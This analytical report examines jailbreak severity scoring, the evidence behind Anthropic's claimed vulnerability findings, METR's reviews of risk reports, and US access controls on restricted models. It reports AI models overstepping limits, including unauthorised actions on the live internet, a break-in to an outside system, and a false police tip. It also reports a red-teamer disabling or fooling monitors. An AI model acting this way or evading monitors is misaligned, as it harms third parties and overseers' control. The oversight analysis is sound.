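It makes sense to compare a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, but those tools keep improving. In June, a universal jailbreak that gave the public the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 would have deserved a very high rating. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same jailbreak might score low on capability gain, or even zero for attacks that both models can carry out. The score would fall even if attackers were doing more damage than before. That would make it a misleading measure of the danger to the public, but the lower score is mostly right for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing Fable 5 would not take Kimi K3.1 Pro off anyone's computer.

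The comparison becomes circular when companies' models share a weakness. If one technique unlocks the same ability in models from two developers, each could argue that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because attackers can use the other. Both jailbreaks would then be rated CJS-0, even if no third tool had the ability. The baseline should exclude abilities that attackers can reach only by jailbreaking another model. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could be read as including or excluding those abilities.

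0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique out of 10, based partly on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it covers and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every model therefore scores higher, whereas Anthropic's scale can reduce the rating to zero if the same ability is available elsewhere. 0DIN's approach is better for deciding which techniques the industry should fix first, while Anthropic's is better for deciding whether one company's model adds to the danger.

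*CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of tests for dual-use hacking skills, grades the output itself instead of measuring it against a baseline that changes over time. Its four levels depend on what the output enables and how much work an attacker still has to do. Code that only proves a flaw exists ranks below code that gives an attacker a dangerous foothold. An exploit for Log4Shell would get the same grade in 2021 and 2026. This makes results easier to compare over time, but an exploit that anyone can already find online would still get a grade that makes it look dangerous.

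### Can several minor jailbreaks add up?

An attack usually has several steps, and improvements at each step multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, which gives about a 6% chance of completing the attack. A jailbreak that raises the chance at one step to 80% raises the overall chance to 10%. Four such jailbreaks, one for each step, raise it to 41%, more than six times the original chance. On a scale where each level is several times as serious as the last, that could justify a higher rating for the combination than for any single jailbreak.

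Anthropic's draft lets a grader raise the level for this reason, but it is unclear whether the grader can still do so once a capability gain of zero has stopped the scoring. The rule should allow it, because answers that add nothing individually may still save an attacker a lot of work when one model supplies all of them. The grader also has to know about the other jailbreaks. An attacker might use one company's model to find a flaw and another's to exploit it, and neither company would see the whole attack. An industry clearinghouse would be more likely to notice it.

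Trajectory Labs built four exploits with the combined help of Fable 5.1 and a weaker model. A scale for jailbreaks would not cover them, because nobody had jailbroken Fable 5.1.

### What the history of CVSS suggests

Software security has had a common severity score, CVSS, for about two decades, and its record is mixed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score does not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that includes more of this context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

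CJS has some of the same gaps. Ease and discoverability help predict whether attackers will use a jailbreak, but they aren't evidence that anyone has. The scale also ignores what the model can do in a particular deployment. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak could do far more damage in a model that can change a company's live systems on its own than in a customer-service chatbot. This difference matters a great deal to the company using the model, but less to a decision to withdraw a public model, because an attacker can open an account and connect the model to whatever tools the attack needs.

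Resilient Cyber would prefer an established industry body to own the scale. Its first choice is OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer. The system covers more than jailbreaks, including problems such as poisoned training data. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

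More alternatives have appeared since. In October, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested single-message attacks on eight open-weight systems and graded the answers on whether they legitimise harm and whether they enable it. In late November Anthropic still called CJS an early draft, and no other developer appears to have formally adopted it. So developers and governments could still reach different conclusions about the same jailbreak.

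### From a rating to a withdrawal

Anthropic's draft does not set a severity level at which a developer should withdraw a model. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. These mitigations could be a new filter rather than a shutdown.

The decision to withdraw a model depends on the developer's other options as well as the severity of the jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak would cause $20 million of extra damage a day and withdrawing the model would cost its users $10 million a day. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing. But if a much stricter filter would stop 90% of the damage and cost users only $1 million a day, the total loss with the filter would be $3 million a day. In this example, withdrawal is better than the filter only if the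 jailbreak would cause more than $90 million of damage a day.

A stricter filter cannot stop a jailbreak that disables the filters altogether. If such a jailbreak also let attackers reliably get help with complete attacks, and no other available model could provide that help, the developer would have good reason to suspend public access at once, even before it fully understood the problem. Attackers can keep the exploits they have already made, so a few days' delay could do lasting harm. Vetted partners could keep their access during the suspension, since they already use the model with fewer safeguards and could help repair the flaws that attackers were most likely to target.

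## Do developers disclose enough to show that the capabilities are real?

Deciding whether a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model requires a good estimate of what the model can do. Outsiders had little evidence for such an estimate in April 2026, because much of Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview rested on software flaws that it could not publish. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. Anthropic chose the few examples that readers saw. Only partners and a few testers, such as AISI, could try the model on their own code.

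Security researchers routinely keep unpatched flaws secret. But a company that was exaggerating its model's abilities could also have cited unpatched flaws as its reason for publishing so little.

### What was missing in April

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities was an extrapolation from 198 reports that contractors had checked by hand. The contractors' severity rating matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the other findings were similar, they had found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

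A random sample of 198 reports would be large enough for a rough estimate, though critics mocked the small number. The margin of error on the 89% would be about four percentage points. But this sample was not random, because Anthropic first sent the contractors the findings it considered most severe.

The post also gave no overall rate of false positives. Schneier and Lie complained that without one, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's "highlight reel" was representative, and they called for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures. It is hard to refuse this on security grounds, since an attacker cannot use a false-positive rate to locate a flaw.

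Critics also wanted to know about failed attempts and human help, which the post covered only partly. The team ran its system on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Several thousand scans of Linux produced no working remote attack, although the model built attacks for someone who already had an account on the machine. Nobody helped with the FreeBSD attack after the first request, but researchers worked with the model to make some browser exploits more severe. The post gave no such details for most other programs, so readers could not work out a general success rate.

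### Does the system card count the flaws?

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a long critique from April, objected that the 244-page system card for Mythos Preview spends only seven pages on cybersecurity and never counts the vulnerabilities the model found there. This is correct. The section in Anthropic's card contains no such count, and no false-positive rate or breakdown of the flaws by severity. It gives test scores and refers readers to the post by Carlini and colleagues for the findings in real software.

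flyingpenguin inferred that Anthropic's researchers had not put their names to the "thousands" and had left the number to the publicity department. That is wrong, because the post names 26 people, and its lead authors did the technical work. Still, the system card is where a developer reports what its model can do, and Anthropic left its most striking claim out of it.

The card disclosed more about the Firefox test than the launch post did. The 181 working exploits came from 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, a result flyingpenguin considered indistinguishable from that of the older Sonnet 4.6.

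The complete results, reproduced in *Firefox 147*, do not support this. Without the two flaws, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Its lead was large with or without them. But the launch post gave the figure of 181 without the qualification that the model had mostly exploited the same two flaws repeatedly. This makes it seem that the model could exploit a wide range of flaws.

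### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic published hash commitments so that people could check its secret findings later. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, or to find a second text with the same code.

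Suppose a tenant discovers that a plastic card opens the back door of her building. She writes a detailed report, runs it through a hash function and posts the resulting code on a public noticeboard on 1 March. The code doesn't reveal the flaw to burglars. On 1 April the landlord replaces the lock and the tenant publishes her report. Anyone can then run the report through the same function. If the result matches the code on the noticeboard, the report existed by 1 March and nobody has changed it since.

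A match between a published hash and a document revealed later does not prove that an exploit worked, that the vulnerability exposed anything valuable, or that Anthropic found it first. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this limit in a footnote, writing that the files they had committed to "could be empty". Their post listed only 15 hashes, some for reports and some for exploit code. Even if Anthropic reveals a matching document for every hash, those documents will provide no evidence about the thousands of other vulnerabilities.

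In May Anthropic began a public ledger of many more hashes, which had 7,349 entries by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each hashed document contains: the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings, and a separate hash of the code demonstrating it. Anthropic normally publishes the full document when the secrecy period ends. Outsiders can then check the hash and, more usefully, follow the steps on the old version of the software to see whether the flaw is real.

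The ledger's dates are less reliable than its hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed a hash. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by late August. If an entry with a June date first appeared in the August update, outsiders can be sure only that the text existed by August. Anthropic could solve this by publishing each hash on the day it is computed, as long as other people keep copies.

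A developer could also publish hashes of many findings and reveal only the ones that turn out well. Anthropic limits this by never deleting a hash. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the entry shows only the hash and a date, so outsiders can count these withdrawals but can't learn what went wrong.

### What the dashboard shows

The ledger is part of a dashboard where Anthropic tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. The first figures below are from 22 May, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The later figures are from Anthropic's 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026).

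| Findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of reports) | 3,635 (71%) |
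| Patched | 97 (6% of reports) | 629 (12%) |

None of this covers what Glasswing partners found in their own software, and news reports have mixed the two up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported in June that only 14% of the programme's 10,000 or more serious vulnerabilities had patches. That figure matches the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic itself had reported to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic gave no overall patch rate for the partners' 10,000. Most of the more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing had helped to uncover by October must also be missing from the dashboard, and outsiders have no public record to check them against.

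### Why 94% is a flattering figure

Anthropic's 94.2% validity rate includes every reviewed finding that describes a real flaw, even if someone has already reported it or maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Such reports can also waste a maintainer's time, but the dashboard has no separate totals for them. If 94 of every 100 reviewed findings were valid, but 15 of those were duplicates and another 20 were not worth fixing, only 59 would be new flaws that needed a repair.

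The firms have also reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so the validity rate among the rest could be much higher or much lower. Anthropic could estimate that rate fairly cheaply, to within about five percentage points, by having the firms check 400 candidates chosen at random from those nobody has reviewed.

The recent rise in the rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the models have become more accurate. By 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and judged 4,576 valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), which leaves 432 rejected. By 2 November the number reviewed had grown by 1,368, yet the number rejected had fallen to 367. Even if every new finding was valid, the number rejected should have stayed at 432, so Anthropic must have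 reversed some verdicts or dropped some findings from the count. In its notes on the update, Anthropic explains that three other totals fell mainly because it had reported the same flaws more than once, but it does not explain the fall in rejections.

### How serious are the flaws?

Anthropic reported that by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were that serious. The figures on the November dashboard look much better. Of 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms gave 1,373 (96%) one of those two ratings.

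The two samples are very different. The November comparison includes only findings on the ledger, meaning those Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports serious flaws first, so the ledger is less likely to include findings that the firms rejected or downgraded. Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, though they rated most of the others "high".

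Maintainers judged Claude's findings more harshly than the firms did. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and a maintainer had rated by late August, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers' ratings are probably the better guide to how much harm a flaw could do, because maintainers know how people use their software and, as Anthropic concedes, often apply rules Claude does not have. By their ratings, about half of these flaws are serious. Garrity also criticised Anthropic for leaving out the individual scores behind each rating, without which nobody can tell why Claude rates flaws so much higher.

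### Patches as evidence

Patches are the dashboard's strongest evidence that the reported flaws are real, because maintainers have little reason to fix a flaw that does not exist. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between May and November, but the number of unpatched flaws also grew, as Anthropic's total reports rose by 3,491 and its total patches by 532.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason still applies to many reports, since the ledger grew from 2,736 entries in late August to 7,349 in November. The low patch rate is therefore poor evidence that the flaws aren't real, but it does mean that maintainers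 have yet to confirm most of them with a fix.

Anthropic's totals for patched flaws do not agree. On 2 November its dashboard listed 629 flaws as patched, but its ledger listed only 217 as fixed, EconoTimes reported. Garrity had found a similar gap in August, with 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Anthropic may wait until it can name the project before marking an entry as fixed, but outsiders cannot reconcile the totals until it says so.

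Garrity also doubted the validity rate because the August ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This criticism is weaker because Anthropic can withdraw an entry for a real flaw, for example when an edit gives the report a new hash or when Anthropic learns that someone else already knew about the flaw.

### Which criticisms has Anthropic answered?

| Missing in April | Published by November | Still missing |
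|---|---|---|
| A count of the flaws | Totals for open-source software, from candidates to patches | A public record of what partners found |
| The false-positive rate | 5.8% of reviewed findings rejected | The rate for findings nobody has reviewed; totals for duplicates and flaws not worth fixing |
| The distribution of severity | Ratings by Claude, the firms and some maintainers | The individual scores behind the ratings |
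| Confirmation from outside | Patches and public security advisories | Confirmation for most of the reported flaws |
| Failed attempts and human help | Examples in the April post | General success rates |

The dashboard has at least addressed the suspicion that the flaws did not exist. In June the ledger lacked even the FreeBSD flaw from the launch post, as Garrity (2026) noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. The November dashboard includes it and around a hundred other entries from the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One of these flaws let attackers forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Anyone can compare these entries with the repaired code.

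But the dashboard cannot show whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview. In May its figures covered only what that model had found. They now include findings from other Claude models and go back to November 2025, about three months before Anthropic began using Mythos Preview to search for flaws. The company does not break the totals down by model, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws a public model found. The dashboard also does not count working exploits, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead. Anthropic could publish both figures without revealing any unpatched flaws.

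Outsiders have to rely mainly on tests to assess claims about exploits. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks whose development the company supported. Benchmarks make it easier to compare models, but most use known flaws, which may have appeared in a model's training data. Previously unknown flaws in real software avoid that problem, so the ledger is useful despite its gaps.

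### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have built similar tools for finding flaws, Codex Security and Big Sleep. flyingpenguin argued that in April Anthropic should have published reports like those from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, with named testers, version numbers, steps to reproduce the flaw and confirmation from the vendor. This is a fair standard for individual flaws. Anthropic's ledger now meets much of it, but only after the period of secrecy ends.

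Reports on individual flaws, however good, do not show how often a model is wrong. To show that, a developer must also publish its rejected and unpatched findings, as Anthropic has begun to do. Garrity, one of Anthropic's more persistent critics, described the company in June as the first organisation to face this problem publicly enough for others to examine. Much of the public evidence for the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from tests, including some by AISI and Irregular. If OpenAI and Google published the same totals as Anthropic, outsiders could compare how often the three companies' tools raise false alarms, although the results would also depend on the software each company searched.

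In June Garrity counted ten findings that Anthropic had kept secret beyond its own 90-day disclosure deadline. In 2027 the company will cut the deadline for serious flaws to 30 days, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). If Anthropic keeps to the new deadline, outsiders will be able to check its claims sooner, but overloaded maintainers will have less time to write a patch before attackers can read the details.

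## Can outsiders check the safety testing?

It is much harder to check a developer's claim that a model is safe enough to use than to check a published software flaw, which anyone can compare with the code that repairs it. How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer lets them see. Most people can only read what the company publishes, while some can test the model. A few evaluators have seen internal evidence, chiefly METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. Auditors with legal powers could demand evidence that a company would rather withhold, but those powers are new.

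| Level of checking | What it involves | Arrangements in 2026 | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Comparing system cards, risk reports and promises | Open to everyone | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Testing | Measuring a model's abilities or attacking its safeguards | FAR.AI on public models; AISI, CAISI and METR on some models before release | Internal monitoring, and models the developer does not share |
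| Inside access | Examining internal data and interviewing staff | METR at Anthropic, with smaller projects at OpenAI, Google and Meta | Evidence the developer declines to share or removes before publication |
| Audit with legal powers | Demanding evidence and penalising refusal | The European Commission since August; independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | Little, if the law covers the model |

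### Promises on paper

Large developers publish safety frameworks that name the dangers they test for and say what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework never mentioned it to 100% for exemplary treatment. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

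Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most of the companies could do far better without developing new methods.

The frameworks contain almost no proof that safeguards suffice. The highest score for showing that safeguards against misuse meet the company's own standard was 25%, mostly for promises to test them. No company set a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described outside verification of these safeguards, and both left it optional. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

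A target would make other kinds of checking more useful, because outsiders who measure a safeguard could then say whether it passed. If Anthropic had promised that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker at least $10,000, readers could have compared FAR.AI's estimate for Fable 5 with that figure.

The scores assess companies' documents, which may not match their conduct. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, while other companies may do more than they write down. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

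### Testing restricted models

Testing gives outsiders their own evidence. Anyone can attack a public model, but the developer decides who may test a restricted one. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. AISI tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and in one test the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI published its own account of the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A tester that can publish unfavourable findings under its own name is a check on the developer, even if it cannot demand access.

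However, testing a model reveals little about how the company monitors its models in use, and nothing about models the company does not share. In mid-July Anthropic's most capable model was known only as Model 2, and the company used it internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers Model 2, but customers and independent researchers could not try the model.

### METR's review of the risk report

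A risk report is a developer's argument about how much danger its models pose and why it accepts that danger. In August Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company's data.

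Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because their conclusion depends on the models' limited capabilities, it will soon be out of date as Anthropic keeps making its models more capable.

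Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to remove them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But people who read only the public version overestimated the monitoring.

### METR's assessment of research speed

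Anthropic allowed METR much wider access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The project took eleven weeks and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees, who conducted some fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal figures on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

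Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR, and its analysis of benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can do little to narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did so because these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to say where a redaction mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

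That is much better than leaving things out silently. But METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR conceded readers must rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Brinsa also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Someone who read only the public sentence might easily have assumed a figure like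 1.3 or 1.5.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Both times, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version, but it did not change the conclusion that the risk was low. A careful reader of the public report would have been roughly right about the risk but too confident.

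METR (2026) had found similar problems in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected the company to revise the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that readers could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

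### How independent is METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit. He also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

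These ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings. In June, METR reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes and brainstorming, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same. A reviewer with no friends at the company might still have been harsher.

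Anthropic has also loosened its terms. It could veto the October review of misalignment risk, but it removed nothing. That month it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The arrangement remains voluntary.

Other developers have allowed less, as far as the public record shows. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI later let METR stress-test its internal monitoring, and METR found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds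 Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR does not list SpaceXAI among the companies it has worked with.

| Company | Framework score | Known inside access for METR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Two long projects, then six staff with near-employee access |
| OpenAI | 33% | Pilot study; stress test of internal monitoring |
| Meta | 21% | Pilot study |
| Google | 20% | Pilot study |
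| SpaceXAI | 16% | None listed |

### Problems that companies find late

Outside reviewers can assess only the problems that someone has noticed. In July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they had no obvious way to tell that an AI model had sent it.

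Anthropic missed other problems for longer. In January an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test because a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such cases in the summer, found three and missed this one. Staff discovered the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, so METR's involvement helped before anyone there had read the material. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also mentions a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months in a classifier for chemical and biological dangers.

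Spot checks would be unlikely to catch incidents this rare. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about. An auditor who read a million of them at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the four. A more practical test would be to plant realistic fake incidents and count how many the company's search finds.

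Reviews also take time. On 5 November, METR published its verdict on the August report's section about automated research, almost four months after the date the section applied to. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, its models had improved in that time as much as they once did in seven months.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called Illinois's law the first state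 law to require annual independent audits.

| Law | Main duties | Does it reach models never offered to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Yes, but the state receives the summaries of risks from internal use, not the public |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Probably much as in California, whose law it resembles |
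| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Annual independent audits from 2028 | It depends on what the auditors must examine |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Give the framework to the Commission's AI Office | Generally only if the developer places the model on the EU market |

California's law treats a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to a third party, so the rules for new releases probably applied to Mythos Preview even though only vetted partners could use it. Model 2 was different because no customer had it. Californian officials may learn about the dangers of an internal model like this, but other people have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

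The incident deadlines would have done little about the delays at Anthropic. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes seven months to notice a break-in still has 15 days to report it. The law also limits "critical safety incident" to very serious events, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, so a false tip in a police spam folder would almost certainly not qualify.

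These laws also depend heavily on what companies promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the technology changes every few months, but an auditor checking a company against a vague promise can only confirm that the company kept it. The fines are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the state's $500 million revenue threshold.

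The EU gives regulators more power, because the Commission can now demand access to models and fine developers. But signatories to the code of practice give their full frameworks to the AI Office, so the public has to trust the regulator to read them critically.

### When is secrecy justified?

Developers withhold evidence for fear of helping attackers or rivals. Fear of attackers justifies hiding the details of a weakness, but rarely its existence. Anthropic could have kept its examples of monitoring failures private and still told readers that those examples made the monitoring look worse.

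The worry about rivals is harder to assess. If certain methods double the speed of AI research, publishing them could help developers with poor safeguards build dangerous models sooner. But a company would want to keep such methods secret even if only to protect its profits. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave both reasons for refusing to show a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR assessment. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so the main danger is a leak. Anthropic could have reduced that danger by letting members read the document under supervision, but White's letter did not offer this.

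Confidential review with published conclusions is the obvious compromise, and METR's work shows that it can produce useful criticism. A second reviewer would make it more trustworthy. If each reviewer had a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, both would miss it only 4% of the time, provided their errors were independent. AISI would be a natural second reviewer, since it already works with Anthropic and answers to a government.

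Redactions could also expire, since a research method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years. The company could publish a hash of METR's unredacted assessment now and the text later, as it does with software flaws.

Independent testers need protection because a developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith. The EU's code of practice asks its signatories for a similar promise, but Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Criminals would also claim to be researchers, so the protection should depend on following rules such as reporting a jailbreak privately and never using it against real targets.

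Such a promise protects only people who can already use the model. For a model like Model 2, the most likely independent witnesses are Anthropic's own employees, so California's whistleblower protection is more valuable there than any promise to outside testers.

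## Should the government decide who gets access?

Until June 2026, the companies that built restricted models chose who could use them. That summer the US government took over some of these decisions through a voluntary scheme, an emergency order and requests that companies found hard to refuse. This partly answers the complaint that a private company should not decide alone which banks and hospitals to protect first. But the government has published even less about its choices than Anthropic has about its own.

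### How the choice moved to Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets the model. It then works with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

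Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and both models went offline. The department relied on export-control law rather than the new order, so the requirement did not strictly contradict Trump's assurance. But developers now knew that turning down a request might lead to similar restrictions.

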